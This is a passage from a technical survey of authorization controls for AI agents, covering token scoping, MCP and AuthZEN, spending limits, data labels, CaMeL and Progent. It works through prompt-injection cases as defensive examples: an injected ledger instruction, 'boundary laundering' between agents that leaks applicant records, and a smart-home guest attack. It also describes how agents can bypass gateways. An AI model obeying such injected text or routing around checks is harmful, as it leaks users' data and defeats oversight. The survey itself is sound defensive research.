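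Shaw ran everything on one laptop with an early version of the software, so how the four places rank is more informative than their exact times. As with Faramesh, even the longest delay is small compared with the time the model takes to write a call, so speed alone is a weak reason to avoid the gateway.

### How credentials lose limits

An approved action may still have to pass through a service that knows nothing about the policy. In Zhou and Zhang's example from earlier, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, but the agent receives a token for the "send mail" scope. Zhou and Zhang state what a system must do to avoid this kind of loss:

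α(ℰ(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

Here *P* is the approved policy, and *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement it. ℰ(*M*(*P*)) is the set of all effects those controls make possible. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The controls must make possible only what the policy permits.

In the example, ⟦*P*⟧ contains one effect, sending the summary to Alice. The token lets the agent send any message to anyone. After translation, the possible effects include sending the summary to Bob, which is outside ⟦*P*⟧, so the condition fails. It fails even if the agent never writes to Bob, because the condition concerns what the agent could do.

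The company could meet the condition by putting a gateway in front of the mail service and having it pass only this summary, and only to Alice. The broad token would then be harmless, as long as the agent had no other way to reach the mail service. The condition restricts only what the controls let through, so controls that block some permitted emails still meet it, although they prevent some of the user's useful work.

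A computer can check the condition if the policy and the descriptions of each tool's effects are written in a sufficiently restricted logical language. The translation must also cover every effect a call might have, and the agent must have no unmonitored way to act. Unrestricted shell commands do not meet these requirements, and they also have no perfect canonical form.

Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which list the data a tool may send, the possible recipients and the changes it may make. A forbidden action can get through if the contract omits an effect, and permitted work can be blocked if it lists effects the tool can't have. Contracts also go out of date. If a summarizing tool starts sending its input to an outside company, the user's original permission may no longer cover that use, even though the tool's name and arguments may stay the same.

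### OAuth tokens for agents

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes how companies give credentials to agents. People often share their own passwords with agents or give them long-lived API keys, which are secret codes for using a service. These keys usually give broad access, anyone who obtains one can use it, and many sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Fisher and Galluzzo argue that these are old identity problems and that companies should begin with existing standards.

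OAuth is the most important of these standards. An authorization server issues an access token to an application, and the application presents the token to the service that holds the data. The token's scopes define what the application may do. Scopes are an improvement on a password, but a scope such as "create refunds" has the same gap as a permission in plain RBAC, since it covers both request A and request B.

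Token exchange, defined in the RFC 8693 standard, lets a program trade one token for another. Silverlock explains that the new token can be narrower in scope or valid for only one service or resource. It can also name the agent currently acting and record earlier ones. The refund agent could exchange a broad company token for one that works only at the payment service. That would protect the mailbox and the payroll system, but the agent could still make request B. The authorization server's policy determines how narrow the new token is.

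With proof of possession, a thief who copies a token from a log cannot use it without the matching cryptographic key. Under RFC 9449, known as DPoP, the authorization server ties the token to the key, and the program must prove with each request that it holds the key. In Silverlock's design, the harness holds the key and the model never receives it.

However, the DPoP proof covers only the method and web address of a request, not its body, query parameters or tool arguments. If the payment service accepts all refunds at one address, proofs for two different refunds contain the same method and address. DPoP therefore shows that the right program is using the token, but not that anyone approved the refund's amount or destination. Silverlock recommends that the harness fix the complete request before asking for a decision, much as Faramesh does with its hash.

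NIST also points to two newer ways to carry finer limits. Rich Authorization Requests let an application ask for specific permissions instead of a general scope. A token could then allow a refund of up to $120 on order 2075, but the payment service would still have to read and enforce that limit. A 2024 draft, *AuthZEN Request/Response Profile for OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, would give these details a standard format that different companies' products could read.

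Transaction tokens carry information about the original authorization from one service to the next. They are meant to help a system reduce authority each time one program passes work to another. NIST describes the specification as work in progress. Bhushan considers the loss of authorization information between services the hardest problem in this area, because the last service in the chain may see a valid token without knowing what the user approved.

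Where a credential is kept also affects whether an agent can get around a check. If the agent holds the payment token, it can skip the gateway and call the service directly. Bhushan advises keeping reusable credentials in a trusted gateway that adds a short-lived one only after the policy engine approves the action. In SUDP, a design that Zhou and Zhang describe, a custodian holds the credentials and carries out the approved operation itself, so an agent that skipped the custodian would have no credential to present to the service.

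### What MCP leaves to the tool server

In the Model Context Protocol specification, a protected tool server is an OAuth resource server, which accepts access tokens, and the agent's software is an OAuth client. A separate authorization server issues the tokens.

These rules help the tool server establish who is calling and whether the token is valid. AuthZed's *MCP authorization patterns* says they do not cover which tools the caller may use, which resources those tools may reach, or how to enforce permissions when a tool runs. AuthZed sells authorization software, but Silverlock also finds that MCP's authorization layer does not define a policy for individual tools or arguments. A tool server could follow the specification and still allow request B.

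The July 28, 2026 revision of MCP did not close this gap. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, describes the revision's authorization changes as refinements without fundamentally new concepts. They include identifying the server that issued a token and requesting additional scopes during a session. The company still has to put the refund rule in the harness, a gateway or the tool server.

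### AuthZEN

A company that checks actions in several places may have enforcement points from different suppliers. Without a common format, each needs custom code to communicate with the policy engine. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, created AuthZEN to provide that format. Its members approved the standard in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions (Jordan, 2026, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*).

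Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a request with a subject, an action, a resource and an optional context. For request A, it could look like this:

```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "employee-17" },
  "action":   { "name": "create_refund",
                "properties": { "amount": 120,
                                "destination": "card-881" } },
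  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "2075" },
  "context":  { "agent": "support-agent" }
}
```

The decision point returns true or false and may add reasons or further requirements. An action can have its own properties, which are an obvious place to put the amount and destination. NIST's 2014 definition of ABAC had no obvious place for them.

AuthZEN assumes that the decision point trusts the enforcement point to send correct values. If a gateway dropped the destination or reported the wrong card, the decision point could not detect the error. Shaw's tests caught this kind of fault by comparing the original call with the request.

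Gazitt and colleagues also advise keeping numbers within the range and precision of a common number format. If Oathpost's hook and decision point had applied the same limit, they would not have disagreed about which inputs were valid. AuthZEN treats an error in an individual evaluation as a denial. But when the whole exchange fails, the enforcement point gets an error message instead of a decision, so it still needs a fail mode.

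### From tool calls to AuthZEN requests

AuthZEN doesn't specify how to turn an MCP tool call into a request. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes a method called COAZ, which includes a mapping from the call to the request in each tool's description. In the paper's example, an agent calls a tool named `get_customer` with a customer number and a case number. The mapping takes the user and the agent from the access token, uses the tool's name as the action and the customer as the resource, and puts the case number in the context.

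The model chooses the customer and case numbers, so a rule that lets employees see only customers in their assigned cases would need to check the case number against company records.

Some calls need more than one decision. Copying a file requires permission to read the source and to write to the destination, so the mapping can produce two requests. A message to the working group's mailing list, *Updated COAZ proposal*, describes a related choice for a tool that fetches files. The policy could check whether the user may call the tool with a certain file name, or whether the user may read that file. The second approach lets a company reuse its existing file permissions, which also apply to any other tool that reads the file. But the mapping must then correctly describe what each tool does, which is the role of α in Zhou and Zhang's condition.

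A gateway, the tool server or the agent's software can request the authorization decision. The server may have no reason to trust the agent's software, and can make its own check. Cerbos' *MCP authorization standards* notes that a denial comes back as a protocol error, so the tool cannot run, and calls this "fail-closed by construction". That is accurate for calls that reach the enforcement point, but the check does not stop a script that contacts the payment service by another route.

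COAZ is unfinished. The proposal became two drafts, a general framework and one for MCP, in the July announcement, *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026). The MCP draft gives every method a default mapping, which individual tools can override. The OpenID Foundation (2026) is also developing a companion draft for actions that need something further, such as a manager's approval, before the policy can allow them.

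### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

AuthZEN standardizes the exchange between an enforcement point and a decision point, but an agent's software must first provide a place to intercept the action. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms expose hooks for this and how safety policies take effect through them. The aim is to let a company use the same controls with different agent frameworks.

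Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* explains the need for ACS. An agent may start in a programmer's editor, call an MCP server and then write to an online application. Standards such as MCP cover how agents communicate, but no standard covered how a defender intervenes, so each security company built controls that worked only within its own products. Pillar is one of those companies and a founding contributor to ACS.

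Employees of another security company, Zenity, helped coordinate the project, which Business Wire describes as open source and under no single company's control. By September 2026, its owners had donated it to OWASP, a software security nonprofit (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a separate project with the same initials, also defines hooks and the information that a policy engine receives. It includes fail-closed handling for when a policy or its supporting evidence fails.

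In AOS, another OWASP specification, the agent's software calls such a hook after the model has chosen a tool and its inputs, but before the tool runs. The hook can return "allow", "deny" or "modify", and "modify" means the tool runs with changed inputs. This can be used to remove a password from a message, but changing the inputs also creates a new action. If one hook approved a refund and another then changed its destination, the system would need to check the refund again.

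A standard hook checks the tool calls that an agent's software sends through it. When an approved command starts a program, that program can open files and network connections without triggering the hook again. The company would need a sandbox or a network check to limit the program, and the payment service would still need its own check on where refunds go.

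## What can a check on a single action not see?

A check on every tool call can still miss harm that several calls cause together. Suppose the company limits its support agent to $200 per refund and $500 per task, and the agent makes four refunds of $150. Each refund is under $200, so a rule about single refunds allows all four, but the fourth brings the total to $600, which is over the task limit.

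To enforce the task limit, the policy engine also needs the amounts of the earlier refunds. With *a*ₙ as the amount of refund number *n*, the full rule is:

allow refund *n* ⇔ *a*ₙ ≤ 200 and *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ ≤ 500

### Several agents, one limit

Tracking the total refunded is easy when one agent makes one call at a time. Suppose two agents share the task and have already refunded $300 between them. Each proposes another $150 refund at the same moment. As with the three simultaneous transfers in AWS's example, the policy engine counts only completed payments, so it allows both refunds and the total reaches $600.

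Giving each agent its own limit does not solve this. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent allowed to buy one item delegates the purchase to two other agents and lets each buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two items. The company could safely split its $500 into $250 for each agent, but then an agent with $100 left could not make a $150 refund even if the other had spent nothing.

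Zhou and Zhang recommend checking the remaining amount and reserving part of it in one indivisible step. For a refund of amount *a*, the step is:

if paid + reserved + *a* ≤ 500, add *a* to reserved; otherwise deny

No other request can come between the check and the reservation. Once one agent has reserved its $150, the other agent's request would bring the total to $300 + $150 + $150 = $600, so the system denies it. When the payment service confirms the refund, the system moves the $150 from "reserved" to "paid".

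### Retries and revocation

If the connection to the payment service times out before a confirmation arrives, the customer may or may not have received the $150, and resending the request could pay them twice. The usual protection is to send the same identifier with each attempt, so the payment service can detect a repeat and pay only once.

This works less well with agents. After a timeout, a conventional program repeats the same request, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may make a new plan. It might split the refund into two payments of $75, or use another tool to issue store credit. These requests would lack the original identifier, so the payment service would treat them as new.

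The reservation limits the damage if the system keeps it until the outcome is clear. With $300 paid and $150 unresolved, a new refund of $75 would bring the total to $525, so the system denies it. But if the unresolved $150 is the only refund so far, two payments of $75 bring the total to just $300, and the customer may still get the money twice. Keeping the reservation forever would block legitimate refunds, so the system has to find out from the payment service what happened, but some services cannot report this.

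The effect of revoking, or withdrawing, a grant depends on how far an action has gone. If a manager revokes the agent's grant after the timeout, the agent cannot retry, but the original refund may still go through unless the payment service cancels it. Revoking access to a database stops future reads, but the agent keeps any data it has already copied, and nobody can recall information that has already reached a recipient.

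An agent may also receive the same authority from two sources. VERA, a 2026 design that Zhou and Zhang describe, lets such an agent keep its access while at least one independent chain of authorization remains valid.

### Can existing policy engines use history?

Actions that are each permitted can combine to produce a forbidden result, even when no amounts are involved. For example, an agent that is allowed to read confidential files and email outsiders can leak a file without breaking a rule about either action. Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing policy engines do not extend to such cases. The paper proposes a central "reasoning plane" that makes each decision and four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) that carry it out.

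Tallam gives five reasons why existing engines fall short, and most of them have counterexamples:

- Plans: Existing engines judge one request at a time, while Tallam wants a decision on a whole sequence before any of it runs. A company could include a plan in its request to Open Policy Agent (OPA), which accepts any structured data. But many agents have no complete plan to submit.
- Subjects: Existing engines judge a single subject, typically the most recent caller, and ignore the people and agents who delegated to it. A request can include that chain as extra data, although some other component has to supply and verify it.
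- Delegated authority: Existing engines have no built-in way to give one agent another agent's permissions minus a few. Macaroons, credentials whose holder can add restrictions but never remove them, already do this outside the engine. Tallam calls them the closest forerunner of the proposal.
- History: Existing engines keep no record of earlier requests. Dogwood, the extension of Cedar, does allow conditions on earlier calls, and so did usage control in 2004.
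- Answers: Existing engines can only allow or deny, while agents also need answers such as "change the arguments" or "ask a person". This is true of Cedar but not of OPA.

Tallam is right about what the engines do by default but goes too far in calling these limits structural. In the same paper, Tallam suggests keeping an existing policy language for decisions on single requests and wrapping it in software that tracks the session. However, the history passed to an engine can be out of date by the time the engine answers, as happened when the two agents' requests were both judged against a total of $300.

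*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger counterexample, SEAgent, which is built on attribute-based access control. SEAgent keeps a graph of which agents, tools and databases have exchanged information. Each agent, tool and database has fixed security attributes, and policies describe paths through the graph that the system should block or refer to the user. A policy can therefore stop an email because of what the agent read earlier. Ji and colleagues report that no attack in their tests succeeded, but they assume that the tools are trustworthy.

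### Lists of forbidden combinations

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, uses a simpler kind of history. The system records the types of action an agent has performed in the session and has a list *X* of pairs that must not occur together. If *H* is the set of types so far, the system denies a new action of type *t* whenever

{*t*, *h*} ∈ *X* for some *h* in *H*

If the list of forbidden sequences includes the pair {read, send externally}, an agent that has read a protected file can no longer email an outsider. An attacker might get around this by having the agent copy the file to a new document and then send it through an internal channel, so Muruaga also lets the list include longer sequences, such as {read, write, send internally}.

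Muruaga proves that no series of allowed actions can produce a forbidden result if the list covers every such result and the system decides on actions one at a time. In 544 simulated data thefts, the complete list stopped every attack, but 39.9 percent succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair from it.

The rules also block harmless work because they apply to types of action, not to the data involved. For example, an agent that has read a protected file cannot email an outsider about something unrelated. Across 949 tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Muruaga's full set of controls lowered task completion by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. The record covers only one session, so an attacker can read a file in one session and send it in another.

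### The Agent Access Model

Muruaga's list and Tallam's planes both add information to each decision. Silverlock's Agent Access Model, which Cloudflare published in August 2026, instead reduces what the agent can do as it works, leaving less to decide.

The model begins with a task template, which a person or an authorized system writes once for each kind of task. It might say that a reconciliation task may read three tables and post to one channel. Each time the task runs, the system combines the template with other limits to set a capability ceiling, the most that the agent can do during that run:

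ceiling = template ∩ authority of whoever started the task ∩ authority of the agent service

The resource's owner and the customer organization can set policies that lower the ceiling further. The system checks every action against the ceiling, and neither the agent nor a person can raise it while the task is running.

A mechanism called the Trust Ratchet then removes capabilities when certain events occur, such as the agent reading protected data. The policy lists these events and their consequences in advance. An agent that received the data first could send it out before the restrictions took effect. The harness therefore releases the data only after every enforcement point has switched to the new restrictions, discarded its stored decisions and confirmed the change.

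Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a company's accounts every night. It downloads a settlement report from a payment processor, compares the report with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. The task has a limit of ten minutes, and its permissions change once the report arrives:

| Capability | At the start | After the report arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Download the settlement report | Yes | No |
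| Open a support case with the processor | Yes | No |
| Read the two ledgers | Yes | Yes |
| Post a structured summary to the finance channel | Yes | Yes |

One ledger entry contains a prompt injection telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case, and the agent tries to do it. A check against only the original permissions would allow the support case, but the Trust Ratchet has already removed that capability, so the harness blocks the attempt. If the agent tries to connect to the processor directly, the network control blocks that too.

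The summary could also carry stolen data, so the agent cannot write it freely. A trusted component checks the result against a fixed format that allows a status and numerical totals but no free text. The agent receives only an identifier for the stored result, and posting that identifier sends the result to the finance channel.

The example also shows a drawback of this protection. The agent can discover a discrepancy only by comparing the report with the ledgers, and by then it can no longer open a support case about it. Someone has to authorize a new task, and any protected data that enters that task must keep its restrictions unless an authorized step relaxes them.

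Silverlock concedes that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over, a summary format that allows too much, or a route that no control covers. Broad restrictions also block harmless actions. The paper describes an architecture and gives no measurements of how often either problem occurs.

### Labels on data

The Trust Ratchet restricts the whole task once protected data arrives, including outputs that contain none of that data. Information-flow control is more selective because it labels individual pieces of data and checks the labels when the agent calls a tool.

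*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system developed at Microsoft that uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted or could contain an attacker's text. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If Alice and Bob may read a contract, and Bob and Carol may read a budget, only Bob may read a summary of both. The summary is trusted only if both documents are.

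Two basic policies use these labels. A consequential action, such as a payment, must depend only on trusted data. A message may go out only if every recipient may read everything in it:

recipients ⊆ readers(message)

The policy on consequential actions makes an agent nearly useless if applied strictly. Once the model has read an untrusted email, everything it writes may reflect that email, so the agent can no longer make a payment. Fides therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text. If the task requires reading the text, Fides gives it to a second, "quarantined" language model that has no tools.

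CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues also introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more completely. One language model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a Python program. Another reads the untrusted data but cannot change the plan. For a refund, the program might look like this:

```
order  = get_order("2075")
email  = read_email(order.customer)
reason = quarantined_model("Why does the customer want a refund?", email)
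refund(order.original_card, order.amount_paid, reason)
```

An instruction in the email can distort `reason`, but it cannot add another refund or change the card. If the program took the destination from the email instead, the instruction could change where the money went. To guard against this, CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks policies before every tool call. A company could set a policy that a refund's destination must come from its payment records.

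Labels cannot stop every leak. If an agent sends a calendar invitation only when a secret project has been approved, sending the invitation reveals the approval, even if the text does not mention it. Costa and colleagues' guarantee does not cover such indirect leaks. Preventing them would require blocking nearly every visible action after the agent had read a secret.

Fides can also restrict the quarantined model to a short answer, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for an injected instruction. Zhou and Zhang warn that a short answer can still do harm. If the question is whether a draft has approval for release, an untrusted "yes" is enough to get the draft disclosed.

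### What labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which some of the data contains prompt injections. Using GPT-4o, they counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent. With label checks, no attacks succeeded against either the ordinary agent or Fides. The percentages of tasks completed without an attack show the cost:

| Area | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | Fides with label checks |
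|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Hiding untrusted text recovered about 8 of the 42 points lost to the checks. Many of the remaining failures were correct refusals, because some banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the variables better and completed 68 percent of the travel tasks with Fides, compared with 41 percent for GPT-4o.

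The perfect security result depends partly on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a company doesn't know in advance where attackers will place their text.

CaMeL reduced task success less on AgentDojo. According to Tallam, it completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found a larger drop when teams of agents, each running with CaMeL, attempted 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The study used no policies on data, and adding them could have lowered success further.

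Most failures happened because CaMeL fixes its plan before it has any data. An ordinary agent that gets an unexpected result can call another tool, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program.

Other researchers try to reduce how many tasks fail because an action is denied. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues have the agent consider labels and policies while it plans. *APPA* (2026), by Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, lets an agent recover from a denial and continue by a permitted route. In 1,320 protected test runs, they observed no successful attacks, with utility between 64.2 and 91 percent. The tasks and models differ from those in the other studies, so these figures do not show which system reduces utility least.

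### When agents delegate to agents

An agent can also pass part of its task to another agent. Tallam's rule for this is that the last agent has only the permissions that everyone before it also has. If *K*₀ is the user's set of permissions and *K*₁ to *K*ₙ are those of the agents in the chain, the last agent may use

*K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ

Expired permissions do not count. The intersection rule prevents a form of the confused deputy problem that Ji and colleagues describe, in which an agent with few permissions asks a more powerful agent to act for it. If an agent without permission to issue refunds asks the refund agent for one, the intersection of their permissions does not include issuing refunds.

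Spending limits need a similar rule. In Muruaga's system, an agent that receives a task also inherits the amount already spent, so delegating cannot reset the total. This limits spending in each delegation chain separately, so two agents working for the same parent still need a shared reservation.

Intersecting permissions does not stop an attack in which every agent has the permissions it uses. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated one with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained an instruction to email them to an outside address. The coordinating agent's planner never received this text, but its program put the summary, including the instruction, in a message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's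 request and sent the data to Julie and to the attacker.

All three agents had followed CaMeL's rules, but the database text changed from untrusted data into a trusted instruction when it passed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each message between agents separate parts for instructions and data. It rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and data keeps its labels as it passes between agents.

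Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, but they caution that attackers who adapt their methods might still succeed. Multi-CaMeL covers only teams in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent, not agents that message one another freely.

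### One agent, several users

All these systems have a single user at the start of the chain. Silverlock considers the problem unsolved for an agent that serves a whole team. Suppose the agent summarizes a discussion using a revenue document that Alice may read but Bob may not, and Bob then asks about the discussion. If the agent answers from its summary, Bob learns something the company meant to keep from him. The same leak would occur if the agent reused an answer it had prepared for Alice.

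The company could run a separate agent session for each person, but the agent would then lose the shared context that makes it useful to a team. It could also limit the agent to information that everyone may see, in which case Alice could not ask about revenue. The Agent Access Model requires one of these choices because it fixes a single authority before a task starts.

Silverlock suggests that labels may eventually offer a better solution. The system would label each document, tool result and stored answer with its permissions, and compare those labels with the rights of whoever is asking. Fides's lists of readers could express this rule. But a language model mixes everything in its context, so a cautious system would have to let only Alice see any answer given once the revenue document was in the conversation.

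Users of a shared agent may also try to use one another's permissions. Ji and colleagues tested a smart-home agent that served an owner and guests. Their attack combined the owner's request to read guests' messages with a guest's instruction to open the front door. It remained practical against SecAlign, a method of training models to resist prompt injection. The agent was allowed to open the door for the owner, so a check on the agent's permissions would not have stopped the attack.

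Silverlock also cites *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which tests a related problem where one user's agent writes to someone else. In its 125 simulated office tasks, agents searched emails, chats and meeting records and then wrote to a manager, a colleague or an outsider. In the standard setup, each task involved four pieces of information the recipient needed and four the recipient should not get.

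Across nine models, the agent disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8 to 50.9 percent of tasks. The worst model disclosed 26.7 percent of all sensitive items. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate but passed on only 53 percent of the information recipients needed. GPT-5 passed on 93 percent and had violations in 27.8 percent of tasks.

Models newer than GPT-5 may do better. Fu and colleagues also relied on language models to simulate the tools and judge the results, though people agreed with the judge in 83 to 91 percent of cases. The failures are still relevant to authorization because the user could read the information and the agent was supposed to write to that recipient, so a rule that checked only the tool and the recipient would have allowed every message.

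Labels on whole documents would be too coarse for these tasks, since one meeting transcript could contain both a fact the recipient needed and one they should not see. Telling the model to withhold sensitive information helped only a little. When Fu and colleagues did this with GPT-5, violations fell from 27.8 to 21.3 percent of tasks, but the share of needed information that reached recipients also fell, from 93 to 81 percent.

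## Who writes the rules for tasks nobody planned?

Least privilege requires a list of the actions a task needs, but an agent often discovers those actions only while it works. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email called "TODOs for the week." The agent learns only after opening the email that it has to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary on Slack.

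A single fixed rule doesn't suit every request. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a payment tool. An assistant needs the tool to issue a refund, but if it also has the tool while summarizing an inbox, a malicious email could cause it to misuse the tool.

The rules also have to cover more than the choice of tools. According to Surapani and colleagues, least privilege for an agent includes how much of a tool's output goes back to the model and how much authority a sub-agent receives. Researchers have tried several ways to produce such rules, and each depends on something different being right:

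| Method | When the rules appear | What the organization has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| People write rules or task templates | Before any request | That the authors foresaw the task |
| The agent takes on roles as it needs them | Before any request, but the agent picks roles during the task | That every role open to the session is safe for it |
| A model writes a policy for each request | After the request, before the agent reads outside material | That the model interpreted the request correctly |
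| A model labels each call, and fixed rules judge the labels | Rules before any request, labels before each call | That the labels are correct |

### Rules written in advance

A company that knows what tasks its agents will do can write rules for each tool, or a template for each kind of task, as in the Agent Access Model. A prompt injection cannot change these rules, because they exist before the agent reads anything. They work better for an agent that checks the same accounts every night than for a general assistant, whose tasks the company cannot foresee.

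People also make mistakes when they write rules. Progent, a system for controlling tool calls, includes software that checks for type errors and overlapping conditions, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) still describes Progent's handwritten policies as error-prone.

*NOMOS* (2026) describes how to compile written policies into checks on tool calls. Its tests on AgentDojo's travel tasks include two failures. In one, an agent added an attacker's event to the calendar because the compiled rule was weaker than the written clause. In the other, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address that the user had named in the request. The written policy did not forbid this, so even a perfect translation would have allowed it.

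### Roles on demand

In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) describe Skilder, their company's system for giving an agent roles during a task. A role contains tools, instructions and limits, such as a maximum refund. The agent starts with four basic tools and a list of the roles available to its session. When it "learns" the Tier 1 Support role, it can use that role's tools, and Skilder blocks calls to any others. If a support conversation turns into a fraud case, the agent can learn a second role and keep the tools it already has.

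Skilder resembles the RBAC sessions that Sandhu and colleagues described, except that the agent activates the roles itself. The dependable limit therefore has to come from outside the model, as with the role-labeling planner that Del Rosario and colleagues proposed. In Skilder, that limit is the list of roles available to the session, which the company fixes at the start.

One of Stettler and colleagues' tests supports this interpretation. A user received ordinary support and then pressed the agent to delete some accounts, claiming that a manager had approved it verbally. The researchers had limited the Skilder session to Tier 1 Support. In 60 runs across six models, the Skilder agents responded safely every time, while agents that had every tool did so 58.3 percent of the time. But a team of specialist agents also scored 100 percent once the researchers limited which specialists it could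 reach. The limit on the session therefore explains the result better than the gradual learning of roles.

No forbidden call ran in any of the 13 scenarios. The tests used simulated versions of Skilder's access checks rather than the live product. Some models, notably Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, often failed because they never finished learning a role, so those runs did not test the access checks.

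In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes narrowing a role further for each task. The role would set the maximum permissions, a classifier would judge the task's context, and company policy would forbid certain combinations.

### A policy for one request

A language model can write a separate policy for each user request. It must do this before the agent reads emails or web pages, because an attacker's text could otherwise influence the policy. *Contextual Agent Security* (Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian, 2025) proposed this method. In its system, Conseca, a model writes the policy from the request, the tools' documentation and other trusted context, and ordinary software then checks each action against that policy. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Conseca completed 60 percent of 20 Linux tasks.

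*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents. Before the agent reads any text from the code repository, the paper's system, CapScope, predicts which permissions the task will need. The predicted permissions become the limit for the whole task. An agent that delegates work can propose permissions for a sub-agent, but only within that limit.

Progent's policies consist of rules that allow or forbid a tool under conditions on its arguments. In the TODO example, one rule lets the agent send Slack messages only to the user's own account, "alice":

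```
allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" }
```

Like Cedar, Progent gives forbid rules priority and denies by default. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, the agent can't follow it because no rule allows the agent to send email.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. They manually allowed read-only, non-sensitive tools, and the model wrote the other rules. The attack success rate fell from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent, and they report that the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without protection. They excluded two AgentDojo attacks meant to steer the agent toward one legitimate hotel over another, because Progent does not cover such manipulation.

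They also compared generated and handwritten rules on Agent Security Bench (ASB), another set of simulated attacks. Generated rules reduced attack success from 70.3 percent to 3.9 percent, while handwritten rules reduced it to zero. Most of the attacks that still succeeded under generated rules used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues believe that people would also struggle to identify these tools without knowing beforehand which ones to trust. The comparison therefore shows the value of that knowledge more than any general advantage of human authors.

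### Who may widen a policy?

A policy based only on the request may be too narrow for the agent to finish the task. For the TODO request, Progent's first policy allows only a search for the email. After the search, the model proposes adding tools for reading other emails and posting to Slack. A malicious email could similarly lead the model to propose harmful permissions, such as permission to send the inbox to an attacker.

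Progent therefore treats updates that add permissions differently from those that only remove them. If allowed(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

allowed(*P*′) ⊆ allowed(*P*)

For example, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent can limit messages to that name without asking anyone. Every other update needs approval. A solver program compares the old and new policies, much as AWS's analysis tool does for Cedar, so a manipulated model cannot get an expansion accepted as a restriction. The solver can determine whether the new policy allows more than the old one, but not whether the task justifies the change.

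The company chooses whether to refuse all expansions, accept them all, set rules for particular tools or ask a person. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues accepted every expansion automatically to represent a careless user, so the solver blocked none of them, and the 1.0 percent result depended on how well the model wrote and updated the policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* criticizes Progent for relying on a model to filter out malicious instructions.

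With updates turned off, 2.5 percent of attacks succeeded. None succeeded when a security-conscious reviewer examined the first policy and every expansion. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so most updates needed no review.

Zhou and Zhang add that a user can authorize some changes in advance, for example by allowing an agent to follow a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions.

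### Sapien's rules about sequences

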